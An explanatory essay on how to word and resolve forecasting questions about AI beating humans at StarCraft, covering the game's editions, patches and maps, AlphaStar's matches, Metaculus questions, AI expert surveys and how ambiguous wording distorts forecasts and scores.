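# Defining StarCraft AI milestones: resolution criteria for matches in Brood War, in Legacy of the Void and on custom maps

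## StarCraft, its versions and the parts of a forecasting question

StarCraft is a series of science-fiction strategy games from the American company Blizzard Entertainment. Two players each build an economy and an army on the same map and try to destroy one another. Professionals have competed at it for more than twenty years, most visibly in South Korea. AI researchers have tested their programs on the series since about 2009, and forecasters have tried to predict when a program would beat the best humans. *AlphaStar* (2019), an announcement from the London AI laboratory DeepMind, reported a win over a top professional, and people have since disagreed about whether those matches settled the question. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because nobody had fixed in advance which game the program had to win or under what conditions.

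### How a game runs

Each player starts with a handful of workers, which gather minerals and gas. Players spend these on buildings, which produce soldiers and unlock better technology, and on new bases, which bring in more income. A player wins by destroying the opponent's buildings, though professionals normally concede well before that if they can see the game is lost. Players call managing the economy *macro* and controlling individual units *micro*. A player who is weak at one can still win through the other, which is one reason people argue about what a given victory proves.

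StarCraft has no turns, and the game continues whether or not a player acts, so players have to make decisions in fractions of a second, as Čertický, Churchill and colleagues point out in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*. The *fog of war* hides most of the map, so players see only the ground near their own units and buildings. To learn what the opponent is building, a player has to send a unit to look, which is called scouting. A player who scouts too late may face an army that requires a quite different defence from the one they prepared.

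Before the game, each side picks one of three races: the human Terrans, the insect-like Zerg or the Protoss, an alien species with psychic powers. The races have different units and buildings, and most professionals specialise in one. Three races make six pairings, counting a race against itself, so a program that has played only Protoss against Protoss has learned one of the six.

Large laboratories became more interested in StarCraft after programs had overtaken the best humans at both chess and Go. DeepMind gives several reasons why StarCraft looked harder. Fog hides information that a chess player could see on the board. A game can last up to an hour, so the benefit of an early choice may not appear for a long time. Players must also act in real time. In DeepMind's encoding of the game, a player has on average about 10<sup>26</sup> legal actions at every time step.

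StarCraft, like rock-paper-scissors, also has no single best strategy, so a result against one opponent is weak evidence about the next. Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* describes a 2011 bot competition in which Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur in 29 of 30, and Aiur beat Skynet in 19 of 30.

### One name, several games

The original StarCraft came out in March 1998, and its expansion, Brood War, followed that December. Brood War added seven units, and the long-running "StarCraft" bot competitions use this version. StarCraft: Remastered, released in August 2017, updated the graphics and sound but did not change the gameplay.

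StarCraft II is a separate game with its own units and professional scene. Blizzard published it in three releases: Wings of Liberty in 2010, Heart of the Swarm in 2013 and Legacy of the Void in 2015. Legacy of the Void added new units and made other changes to multiplayer, and AlphaStar played this version.

"StarCraft" in a headline may mean any of these, and a reader often has to work out which from the date or the players' names. The name became more ambiguous in September 2026, when Blizzard announced an open-world shooter for 2030. Beebom's *StarCraft Open-World Game Announced at BlizzCon, Coming in 2030* (2026) gives the game's title as simply "StarCraft", while Complex's *‘StarCraft’ Is Finally Coming Back* (2026) calls it StarCraft 3 and gives spring 2030 as the target. A question with a deadline in the 2030s that says only "StarCraft" may therefore cover this shooter as well as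 the real-time strategy games.

### Patches, maps, ladders and bots

Even a single edition changes over time. A *patch* is a numbered update that can alter the rules or the strength of a unit. AlphaStar's first matches against professionals used version 4.6.2 of StarCraft II. The first StarCraft has changed much less often, and its April 2017 update was its first in over eight years.

A *map pool* is the set of maps allowed in a tournament or ranking season. Organisers differ on whether to reveal it. In 2011 the AIIDE competition, part of an academic conference on AI and games, put its ten maps online months in advance. Čertický and colleagues explain that the rival CIG competition kept its maps secret so that entrants could not build knowledge of them into their programs. A *custom map* is one from outside the official pool. It may keep the standard rules or replace them.

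A *ladder* is an online ranked system that matches players and rates them by their results. In StarCraft II, the rating is a number called the match-making rating (MMR). Bots have had their own ladders for years, so a claim that a program reached "the top of the ladder" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the ladder was for humans or bots.

*APM* (actions per minute) counts the commands a player issues. Many of those commands do nothing, because players repeat keys out of habit or to stay warmed up. *EPM* (effective actions per minute) leaves out the redundant ones. APM can be much higher than EPM. DeepMind added a note to its chart explaining that one human opponent's APM looked so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys.

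A *bot* is any program that plays the game. Its author may have written its rules by hand or trained it on data, and the author may be an AI. Bots usually play through a *scripting interface*, software that lets a program read the state of the game and issue commands without a screen, mouse or keyboard. Brood War's interface is BWAPI, which dates from 2009. Its developers reverse-engineered the game, and Churchill explains that it works by reading and writing the game's memory while the game runs.

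### What a forecasting question consists of

A forecasting question asks for a prediction that somebody can later check. Metaculus, an online platform that collects probabilities from thousands of people and scores them, mostly uses the forms "will X happen by date Y" and "when will X happen". A question's *resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding whether it resolves as yes, no, a date or void. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, because forecasters accept that the text decides their score. If two careful forecasters reasonably interpret the criteria differently, one of them will probably score badly through no fault of their own.

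Resolution criteria have to describe an event, and ordinary words are often too vague to do this well. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" "Expand" could mean that the self-driving taxi company issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these may happen months apart. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that depended on the meaning of "regularly sell" and "restaurant". Near the end of 2021, it was still so unclear who had won that an arbiter had to decide.

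A deadline needs a date, a time zone (Metaculus assumes UTC if the author names none) and a statement of what has to happen by then. DeepMind's program beat its strongest opponent on 19 December 2018, but the company didn't publish the result until 24 January 2019. A question that closed at the end of 2018 would therefore have resolved yes if it required only the match to have happened by then, but no if it required a public report.

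A question's source is the record used to resolve it, such as the tournament organiser's results page or a press report. Sources disappear or change their methods over the years. Metaculus's administrators try to replace a defunct source with a functional equivalent unless the question forbids it. This is a sensible default, but it leaves them a choice that the question's author could have made.

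The last part of a forecasting question is its rules for odd cases. In 2010 the organisers of the first CIG competition used custom-made maps, which crashed the terrain-analysis software that many of the bots relied on, and they announced no winner. A question about which bot would win would have needed a rule for that outcome. Metaculus handles questions that cannot be settled in two ways. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the text did not provide for them, or when an assumption behind the text turned out to be false. A question about the 2010 winner that lacked such a rule would fall under annulment, because everyone knew what had happened.

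A common way to check a forecasting question is the *clairvoyant test*, which comes from decision analysis. Imagine someone who knows every event and every measurable quantity, past and future, but has no judgment. The question passes if this person could answer it without asking what the author meant. Words like "top" or "convincing" are a problem because they call for an opinion, which facts alone can't supply. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide that takes the test from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, gives an AI example that does poorly on it: "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" A clairvoyant could list everything the system ever did and still not know how to tell one goal from another. For themes this broad, the guide recommends asking several narrow questions instead of a single broad one.

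### "An AI beats a top human at StarCraft"

Most people would say they understand this sentence. The clairvoyant would have to send it back with queries on nearly every word.

- **"An AI"**: Does a bot with hand-written rules count, or only one that learned to play? What about a language model that writes a bot and then stands aside? May the developers enter a different program in each game?
- **"Beats"**: Is one game enough, or does the program have to win a series, and of what length? Does a win count if the human's computer crashed? Does a later defeat in a rematch change anything?
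- **"A top human"**: This could be the reigning champion, any salaried professional or anybody above some rating. It also matters which race the human plays. AlphaStar's first professional opponent was a Zerg specialist who played Protoss for the occasion.
- **"At StarCraft"**: Which edition and patch? Which races and maps, and does a custom map qualify?
- **Left out altogether**: what the program may see, how fast it may act, by when it must win, who reports the result, and what the verdict is if nobody ever arranges a match.

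Each gap can reasonably be filled in several ways. Two editions, two kinds of opponent and a choice between one game and a series already give eight different claims. Some of these could be true while others are false in the same year.

### Unambiguous, fair, informative

If the author fills every gap, the question is *unambiguous*, meaning that informed, independent judges with the same facts reach the same verdict. Unambiguity is valuable, but it is easy to confuse with other good qualities of a question.

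A match is *fair* when neither side gains from differences in perception, control or access that the test is not meant to measure. An unfair match can still be easy to judge, for example when the question names the champion, the map, the patch and the day but lets the bot see through the fog of war while the human cannot. Forecasters may also disagree about a match played under conditions that both sides accept as even, if it is unclear whether the human was good enough to count as "top".

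A question is *informative* about AI capability to the extent that its answer should change people's beliefs about what AI can do. This is also separate from fairness. One of the events at the first AIIDE competition, in 2010, removed the fog of war for all players, allowed only Protoss and banned late-game units. Eight bots entered on equal terms, and the result was clear. The winner, MimicBot, copied its opponent's build order and took an economic advantage wherever it could, which was a good plan when it could see what the opponent was building. Researchers learned almost nothing from its victory about whether a program could scout.

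The answer to a forecasting question sometimes depends on something other than how capable the programs are. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* calls this a trivial pathway and gives an example from the video game Dota 2. Forecasters who had to predict how efficiently the best program of 2020 would learn could do well by guessing whether OpenAI would build a new one. StarCraft questions are very vulnerable to the same problem. If no laboratory chooses to play a champion before the deadline, even a clear question resolves no, and that result is mostly evidence about what laboratories chose to work on.

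The choice of source can cause a similar problem. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved negatively.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried to measure how informative forecasting questions are. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 forecasters with strong track records, and produced 75 questions whose answers would shift the participants' views of AI risk. They then elicited a "Value of Information" for each question with respect to one distant outcome, whether AI will cause human extinction. A perfectly worded StarCraft question could still score poorly on such a measure, and tightening the wording might lower its score further.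 Naming a single patch and a single map removes disputes, but it also makes a win weaker evidence about the rest of the game.

The main dates are these:

- **1998**: Blizzard releases StarCraft and Brood War.
- **2009–2010**: BWAPI opens Brood War to bots, the first bot competition takes place, and StarCraft II appears.
- **2015**: Blizzard releases Legacy of the Void.
- **2017**: StarCraft: Remastered comes out.
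- **2019**: DeepMind presents AlphaStar in January and describes a later version in *Nature* in October.
- **2026**: Blizzard announces a shooter named "StarCraft" for 2030.

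## How StarCraft forecasts were worded and resolved

AlphaStar's matches against two professionals in December 2018 are the main evidence for several conflicting verdicts on whether AI has beaten humans at StarCraft. One Metaculus question resolved on the day DeepMind announced the results, while a second, with a stronger opponent in its title, went unmet for four years. In 2023 a person scoring a survey of AI researchers first judged its StarCraft milestone met, then changed the verdict to unmet. A timeline from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, lists 2018 as the year AI surpassed the human range. The disagreement was almost entirely about what the question required, rather than who had won which games.

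### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus question 403, *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional…*, was about beating human professionals at StarCraft II and drew 258 forecasters. Their final median was 8 August 2019, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 29 January 2019 to 29 July 2020. The question resolved as 24 January 2019, five days before the start of that range.

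That is the day DeepMind published its results. AlphaStar had won in December, but the choice between the two dates made little difference in this case.

The word "impressive" is a bigger problem. The first principle that Metaculus lists for its questions is that everyone should understand, both beforehand and afterwards, which outcomes count. Whether a win is impressive is a matter of opinion, and in 2019 well-informed people disagreed. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, one of the two professionals who lost to AlphaStar, called it "extremely impressive" in a tweet reproduced by Fortune (2019). Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, agrees that people generally saw the result as an impressive achievement. But he thinks the complaint that soon followed, that AlphaStar had won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human, is mostly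 correct. Someone who held that view could accept every game result and still say that the defeat wasn't impressive in the way that mattered.

*When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019) set a harder test. It opened as Metaculus question 3272 on 17 November 2019, after DeepMind had described a later version of AlphaStar in *Nature*. The question drew 154 forecasters, closed on 30 November 2023 and resolved on 12 December as later than the closing date. The community's final forecast was also "later", but this is weak evidence of foresight, because anyone who updated in the last week could see that the event hadn't happened.

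This title uses a rank instead of the adjective. Whether a player is in the top 10 can be looked up once somebody has chosen the ranking. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, the stronger of AlphaStar's two opponents in December 2018, seems to have finished 13th in that year's StarCraft II World Championship Series Circuit, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020). The announcement of a win over him was enough for question 403. It would not have been enough for question 3272, even if that question had accepted old matches, because he was three places outside the top 10 on that ranking.

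This comparison uses the two questions' titles and recorded results, not their full criteria or comments. The titles don't define "impressive" or specify which ranking to use, though the full criteria may have done so.

Question 3272 may also have resolved as "later than 30 November 2023" partly because nobody arranged the match, since that answer would be correct even if a program could have won. The resolution therefore doesn't show that AI still couldn't win after four more years.

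A third question, Metaculus' *Will the SAIDA Starcraft bot win the Student Starcraft AI Tournament?* (2019), opened on 2 January 2019, three weeks before DeepMind's announcement. It names one bot and one tournament, and the organisers' rules fix the edition, the maps and the opponents, so the resolver needs only the name of the winner. The community gave 50%, and the question resolved no. Because the wording left so little to interpret, that 50% almost entirely reflected beliefs about how the bot would do. But only 33 people took part, and an outsider could have learned little from either answer about whether AI could beat a good human.

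### The 2016 survey milestone

A 2016 expert survey avoided the problem of laboratories that don't bother to play, but only 24 of its respondents considered StarCraft, the smallest group for any task. The survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), collected forecasts from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It covered 32 narrow tasks, and each respondent got four at random.

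Respondents to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* forecast when it would be feasible for an AI to beat the best human StarCraft II players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". *Feasible* meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, regardless of whether any would.

This definition is about capability itself, so a lack of interest among laboratories doesn't produce a false "no". But feasibility isn't an event. If DeepMind moves its staff to other projects, nobody will be able to look up what they could have achieved with another year of work on StarCraft. A question about feasibility would therefore do poorly on the clairvoyant test.

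The rest of the item has its own gaps:

- "The best human players" could mean professionals in general or the few at the very top.
- "Given a video of the screen" could restrict only what the program sees while it plays, or also what its developers may train it on.
- Nothing in the item limits how fast the program may act.

Respondents had little time to think about any of this. The researchers told them the entire questionnaire should take a median of 12 minutes, according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*.

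The published forecast for StarCraft was a median of six years, or 2022. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the number of years until each of three fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and asked the others for the probability by each of three fixed dates. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the point where the average reached 50% as the forecast.

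People answer the two versions of the question differently, even though they are logically equivalent. The clearest example is the survey's main question, about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%, when a consistent answer would have been about 50%. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate, so they averaged the two. The StarCraft figure of six years is such an average. Among respondents who saw only the fixed probabilities, the medians were two years for a 10% chance, five for 50% and ten for 90%.

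Summaries of the forecast left out its conditions. A chart caption in the 2017 paper describes every milestone shown, including StarCraft, as AI matching or surpassing "human expert/professional performance", and refers readers to the supplement for the full descriptions. Lubin, reporting on the survey for the news site Inverse, wrote that after six years AI would likely "beat us at Starcraft". This version omits the requirements that the AI play from video of the screen and reach a 50% win rate against the best players. A reader who knew only this version could have considered the forecast fulfilled in January 2019, more than three years early.

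### Later editions of the survey

AI Impacts kept the StarCraft item in its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and about 250 estimates per task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the survey repeated all 32 tasks from 2016 with only minor edits, "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be achieved". Constant wording is good practice for measuring change, but it meant that a researcher who thought AlphaStar had achieved the task in 2019 and one who thought no program had come close both forecast it as a future event, and their answers went into the same average. StarCraft was not among the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years.

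A separate survey in late 2019 seems to have dropped the StarCraft question. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) list a 2016 value for winning at StarCraft but leave the 2019 cell blank. They had gone back to the 2016 respondents about eight months after DeepMind's announcement and could match 49 of them with their earlier answers. If they had asked about StarCraft again, they could have seen whether people who made forecasts before the matches now thought AI had reached the milestone.

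### Scoring the milestone in 2023

Grace and colleagues had hoped that the near-term milestones would supply "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". In February 2023 a researcher tried to use them this way, judging which of the 32 tasks AI had achieved. The feasibility definition was too hard to apply directly, so the researcher asked whether a laboratory had met the milestone and said so publicly, allowing a year beyond the forecast date. Outsiders can check this more easily, but it is stricter than the survey's test, because a laboratory may be able to do things it has never tried.

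The scorer first marked the StarCraft forecast as achieved. A commenter objected that AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players but not the champions. The commenter accepted that a year of concerted effort might change this, but considered that speculative. The scorer agreed, reasoning that if "the best human players" meant professionals, AlphaStar had beaten them more than half the time. If it meant the very best, there was little evidence, and the human players had been handicapped. The scorer decided that the phrase should probably mean the very best, and changed the verdict.

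Another commenter thought either verdict was reasonable. AlphaStar had not beaten the best humans more than half the time, and it had not played from the pixels on a screen. But DeepMind had deliberately slowed it down, and the survey never mentioned a speed limit. This commenter saw no reason why an unrestricted program couldn't beat the best humans, or why a laboratory couldn't train an image classifier to turn the screen into the inputs AlphaStar needed. The verdict depends on whether the survey implied a realistic speed limit and on how much unfinished work "feasible" allows. This seems sound as a reading of the survey's text, while the scorer's final verdict is a reasonable guess at what respondents had in mind.

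The reversal did not change the experts' score for StarCraft. The scorer used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Five and a half years after the survey, the experts' forecast for StarCraft counted as 50%, which scores 0.25 under either verdict. Their average over all tasks worsened from 0.19 to 0.21 because of a second milestone that the scorer changed at the same time. For a forecast of 10% on StarCraft, the score would have improved from 0.81 to 0.01 when the scorer reversed the verdict because of an argument in a comment section.

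The scorer estimated that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. Each milestone had either been met or not by then, so the doubt was partly about the facts, but a good part of it was about what the milestones meant.

### "Superhuman" in 2018

Korzekwa used the December 2018 matches to study how long AI takes to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans, measured by the ability of humans and programs to beat one another. He writes in his summary that StarCraft programs took about 21 years to go from beginner level to "high professional human level". His table gives the same 21 years, from 1998 to 2018, as the time from beginner to "superhuman", and labels everything after 2018 "above superhuman". The table was still in the version he last updated in March 2021.

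Between the summary and the table, he writes that the win over MaNa does not imply that AlphaStar was the stronger player in general. He adds that the comparison depends on how narrowly one defines the task, since a program that may not issue commands faster than a human will do less well. The table therefore lists AlphaStar as superhuman, although he would not rank it above the 13th-placed player on the circuit. If "high professional" is the right description, AI had not finished crossing the human range in 2018, and 21 years is only a lower bound on the time needed to cross it.

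The timeline also starts and ends with different games, as the beginner-level bots of 1998 played Brood War and AlphaStar played StarCraft II. This may not matter much for a rough historical estimate, but it would be a serious defect in a forecasting question.

### Irpan's conditional predictions

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, dealt with some of the same uncertainty by making his forecasts conditional. In February 2019, shortly after DeepMind showed the matches, he made two predictions for the following year, which he quotes and reviews in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, a blog post from that November. If DeepMind added no restriction except taking away AlphaStar's view of the whole map at once, he thought the program would be able to beat any professional in a best-of-five series, in any pairing of races and on any set of maps. If DeepMind also limited the program's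 actions per minute, he thought this was less likely, but still more than 50% likely.

DeepMind did add limits, so by November Irpan considered the first prediction no longer relevant. He recalled giving the second a probability of perhaps 55% and lowered it to about 45%, assuming DeepMind was still working on AlphaStar, though he had lost track of whether it was.

These two predictions separate what Irpan believed about AI under each set of rules from the question of which rules DeepMind would choose. A single prediction that AlphaStar would "beat the professionals within a year" would have mixed the two. However, "will be able to beat any pro" is a claim about ability, so it has the same problem as the survey if nobody plays the series. Irpan also attached no probability to the first prediction, only "I think", so it would have been hard to score if its condition had held.

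In July 2019, after Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the human ladder, Irpan made a third, unconditional prediction that it would beat everyone there. He later called this "rather decidedly wrong", since AlphaStar was very strong but lost some of its games. He explained that he had read too much into the announcement. DeepMind had usually gone public only when it was very confident of a result, so he took the news as a sign that AlphaStar was already unbeatable. He came to think that DeepMind had disclosed the trial partly for legal reasons.

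### What ambiguity costs a forecaster

The cost of an unclear question can be worked out with a simple example. Suppose the question is whether an AI will beat a top human at StarCraft by some date, and the resolver might read it in either of two ways. On the loose reading any professional counts. On the strict reading only the reigning champion does. A forecaster gives 90% under the loose reading and 20% under the strict one, and thinks the resolver equally likely to adopt either. The best single answer is the average:

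0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55

The Brier score is (1 − 0.55)² = 0.2025 if the question resolves yes and 0.55² = 0.3025 if it resolves no. The table compares these scores with what the same person would have scored by forecasting 90% or 20% if they had known the reading in advance.

| Resolver's reading | Outcome | Chance of this case | Score at 55% | Score with the reading known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
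| Loose | Yes | 45% | 0.2025 | 0.01 |
| Loose | No | 5% | 0.3025 | 0.81 |
| Strict | Yes | 10% | 0.2025 | 0.64 |
| Strict | No | 40% | 0.3025 | 0.04 |

The hedged 55% scores better than the confident answer in two of the rows, because the forecaster was wrong about the game, but these rows are rare. Weighting each row by its probability gives an expected score of 0.2475 at 55%, against 0.125 when the forecaster knows the reading. Someone who knew nothing about StarCraft or AI could answer 50% and be sure of 0.25, so the ambiguity removes nearly all of this forecaster's advantage over them.

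If *w* is the chance of the loose reading, and *a* and *b* are the forecasts under the two readings, the expected extra error from ambiguity is *w*(1 − *w*)(*a* − *b*)². Here it is 0.25 × 0.7² = 0.1225. The error is zero when both readings deserve the same forecast, and it grows with the square of the gap between the two forecasts. Some people report gaps larger than the 70 points used here. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, a commenter on a 2026 forecasting contest wondered what would count as a song made by AI and gave estimates from "like 80% to 5%" depending on the criteria. With equal weights, the stated forecast would be 42.5% and the expected extra error about 0.14. Another commenter replied that the criteria were one click away, so some of this error comes from people forecasting from the title alone.

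In the StarCraft example, a win over the champion also counts as a win over a professional, so whenever the strict claim is true, the loose one is too. The forecaster's numbers therefore imply a 20% chance that both claims come true, a 10% chance that neither does, and a 70% chance that an AI beats some professional but not the champion. In that last case, the verdict depends entirely on the resolver, even if everyone agrees on what happened. AlphaStar's results in 2018 and 2019 roughly fit this case.

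### What a pooled forecast measures

Platforms and surveys rarely publish one person's forecast. They combine many, and readers treat the result as what informed people believe about AI. Four invented forecasters show what can go wrong:

| Forecaster | Forecast if loose | Forecast if strict | Chance of the loose reading | Stated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 50% | 55% |
| B | 90% | 20% | 90% | 83% |
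| C | 90% | 20% | 10% | 27% |
| D | 60% | 10% | 90% | 55% |

A, B and C agree completely about AI, but their stated forecasts span 56 percentage points because they differ on which reading they expect the resolver to use. A and D state the same number, although D gives AI a lower chance on both readings. Each stated number depends on three beliefs, and readers can't recover them from the last column alone.

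Averaging forecasts doesn't solve the problem of ambiguous wording. Grace and colleagues are right that combining individual predictions can greatly improve on those of a random individual, but this works best when people make different mistakes that partly cancel. The resolver's choice of reading affects every forecast at once. If most forecasters expect the loose reading and the resolver takes the strict one, they will be wrong in the same way, and adding more forecasters won't help.

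The same mixture can produce a trend when nobody has changed their mind about AI. Suppose a moderator's remark leads forecaster A to raise the chance of the loose reading from 50% to 75%. A's stated forecast rises from 55% to 72.5%, which could be mistaken for a response to a stronger program. A cruder version of this mistake would be to treat the two Metaculus questions as successive forecasts for "AI beats humans at StarCraft". Forecasters ended one with a median of August 2019 and the other with a date after November 2023, so expectations would seem to have slipped by more than four years. Much of that gap comes from the different opponents named in the titles.

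Repeated surveys are safer because the wording stays the same, but how people interpret it can still change. Grace and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the aggregate forecast moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. For a task like StarCraft, such a move could come from new beliefs about what programs can do or from new opinions on whether AlphaStar had already accomplished the task.

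Wording can also affect forecasts by much more than the changes people hope to detect. In the 2023 edition, the researchers' aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, 13 years earlier than in 2022. For the automation of every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. This 69-year gap is about five times as large as the change from 2022 to 2023. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it, but they list different interpretations of the questions among the possible causes.

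## Choosing the edition, patch, races and maps

A StarCraft claim that covers both editions can require a win in either one or in both. "An AI beats a professional at Brood War or StarCraft II" is easier to satisfy than a claim about one edition, and "at Brood War and StarCraft II" is harder. If a forecaster gives 60% for StarCraft II and 30% for Brood War, the "or" version should get between 60% and 90%, and the "and" version between 0% and 30%, depending on how much the two events overlap. A title that specifies only "StarCraft" could mean either version. Patches, races and maps raise the same problem.

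### Edition

Brood War makes players do much more by hand than StarCraft II does. A Brood War player can select at most 12 units or one building at a time, so moving a large army takes several orders. New workers stand idle until the player sends them to mine. In StarCraft II a player can select a whole army or several buildings at once, and can set a mineral patch as the destination for new workers so that they start mining automatically. Units also find their way around obstacles much better than in Brood War, where they get stuck on ramps or take odd routes, and professionals use many commands to correct them.

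These chores are easy for a typical bot. DeepMind notes that most bots before AlphaStar controlled each unit independently and issued thousands or even tens of thousands of actions per minute. Such a bot gains more from its speed in Brood War, where its human opponent has more to do by hand. But Brood War would be harder for a program held to human speed, because each command achieves less there. Which edition is harder for a machine therefore depends partly on the limits on its input. Brood War's poor pathfinding makes extra work for programmers either way. Čertický and colleagues describe three Brood War bots, CherryPi, tscmoo and LetaBot, with their own pathfinding code.

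Researchers also have different tools for the two games. Blizzard provides an official interface for StarCraft II and has released a large set of anonymised human games, from which AlphaStar first learned to play. Brood War bots depend on BWAPI. Churchill explains that the AIIDE competition stayed with Brood War because the StarCraft II interface did not yet have everything the organisers needed.

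Success in one edition does not establish success in the other, because a program trained on StarCraft II cannot play Brood War without new software. Programmers can sometimes adapt work from one game to the other. UAlbertaBot led to CommandCenter in 2017, which Čertický and colleagues call the first bot able to play both games. AlphaStar's training method might carry over too. DeepMind said in January 2019 that the same method would work for any of the three races, and there is no obvious reason why it should fail on Brood War. But most match questions are about what somebody has done, so the possibility that a method would carry over does not settle them.

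### The Brood War record against humans

No Brood War bot has a known result comparable to AlphaStar's. The AIIDE organisers put an expert human against the top bots in 2010, 2012 and 2015. In 2017 Churchill told MIT Technology Review that the competition's bots generally played at a "low amateur" level and had never beaten a proficient human.

Sejong University in Seoul arranged a better-documented test later that year. Song Byung-gu, a professional who had won the World Cyber Games in 2007, beat four bots one after another in a total of 27 minutes, according to BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. One of the bots made 19,000 actions per minute, while top humans reach about 600, so speed alone was not enough. Lee (2021), in *AI still has long way to go*, reports that the university's own MJBot lasted about ten minutes and the other three, ZZZKBot, TSCMOO and Facebook's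 CherryPi, less than six minutes each. Song found the bots' play stereotyped and their combat decisions weak.

Two weaker humans also played at the event and did much worse. Čertický and colleagues, who leave out CherryPi, describe nine games in which three humans each played three bots once. A middle-level player lost all three games. A novice lost to ZZZKBot and TSCMOO, and beat MJBot only because a programming bug stopped it from finishing the game. So the claim "bots beat humans at Brood War" was true that week only of ordinary players, not of a professional. One game per pairing is weak evidence, but Song won quickly enough to leave little doubt that he was much stronger than the bots.

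There seems to have been no publicised Brood War match between a bot and a professional between then and October 2026, although a game on a live stream would be easy to miss. A copy of the AIIDE home page from October 2025 still states that the best humans are ahead, but the statement is undated and may be years old.

The 2017 results are a poor guide to today's bots. In *Steamhammer*, Scott (2026) describes the latest version of his Brood War bot, finished on 15 October 2026. Its rating when playing a random race has fallen since the previous release, even though it plays better, because rival bots have improved rapidly in recent months. Scott suspects their developers are using AI to write code. The ratings come from BASIL, a ladder on which bots play only other bots, so they don't show how close any bot is to a professional. *StarCraft strategy learning refinement using replay snapshotting*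 (Krištofík and Hanková, 2025) also uses BASIL, and reports a 56% win rate there for a bot that uses strategies extracted from a large collection of past games.

A forecast from 2017 shows why the edition matters. MIT Technology Review asked Churchill when a bot could beat a professional like Byun Hyun Woo or Lee Jaedong, and he estimated five to ten years. Byun was the reigning StarCraft II world champion, while Lee had made his name in Brood War. AlphaStar beat a StarCraft II professional less than two years later, so the estimate was much too long for that edition. For Brood War, the ten years have nearly passed and nobody appears to have staged the match.

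StarCraft II is the better choice for an author who wants continuity with AlphaStar, or who expects a large laboratory to make the attempt. Brood War suits questions about hobby and academic bots, which enter public competitions every year. A clause for the first case could be:

> Both players use StarCraft II: Legacy of the Void. A win at Brood War, StarCraft: Remastered or any other game with "StarCraft" in its title does not count.

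An author who wants to accept either edition should list both, joined by "or", because an easier or better-funded attempt in one game could then decide the question.

### Patch

Bot tournaments have stayed on version 1.16.1 of Brood War. AIIDE's *Tournament Rules* for 2025 require it for every game, and they specify full one-on-one games with the fog of war on. Professionals now use a newer version. The ASL, a Korean professional league, plays StarCraft: Remastered, according to Financial News' *Park Sang-hyun Claims First Career Victory at Soop StarCraft League* (2025). A question that requires "the current version" could therefore exclude the software that most bots use, while one that specifies 1.16.1 would require the professional to go back to an old program. The gameplay is the same in both, so the question can safely allow either.

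A frozen version also keeps its bugs, and the version number doesn't determine which of them a bot may exploit. AIIDE permits eight tricks that exploit quirks of the engine and forbids all others. For example, a bot may use the "mineral walk", in which workers sent to mine pass through units that would normally block them. It may not use the same trick with gas to slip through a blocked entrance, and can be disqualified for trying. Without an agreed list, one side may claim a win that the other regards as cheating.

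> All games use Brood War 1.16.1 or any version of StarCraft: Remastered with the same unit statistics and rules. Both players may use only the engine tricks that AIIDE's 2025 rules permit.

The version of StarCraft II is harder to specify because Blizzard keeps changing the game. AlphaStar's first matches used version 4.6.2, but for the 2019 trials on the human ladder, Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* gave the version only as "the latest". Anyone repeating the test years later has to work out the version from the dates.

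Even a patch number may not identify the version of the game precisely enough. A game from 20 October 2025 on the replay site SC2ReplayStats (2025) has the version 5.0.15.95299, while one from 29 April 2026, on SC2ReplayStats (2026), has 5.0.15.96883. Both are patch 5.0.15, but the last part, the build number, differs. The new build may have fixed only minor faults or changed something that matters in a match. Recording the full version number takes no extra effort and makes it possible to check.

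The main argument for freezing a StarCraft II patch is that everyone knows what the test is. Two programs that play a year apart face the same game, and a late change to one unit can't decide the result. But a frozen patch increasingly favours the machine. Each AlphaStar agent played up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft II during its two weeks of training, all of it on one patch. A laboratory could do the same with a 2026 patch at any later date, while human professionals would have spent the intervening years practising something else. By 2032 a program's win on that patch could partly reflect the human's lack of practice.

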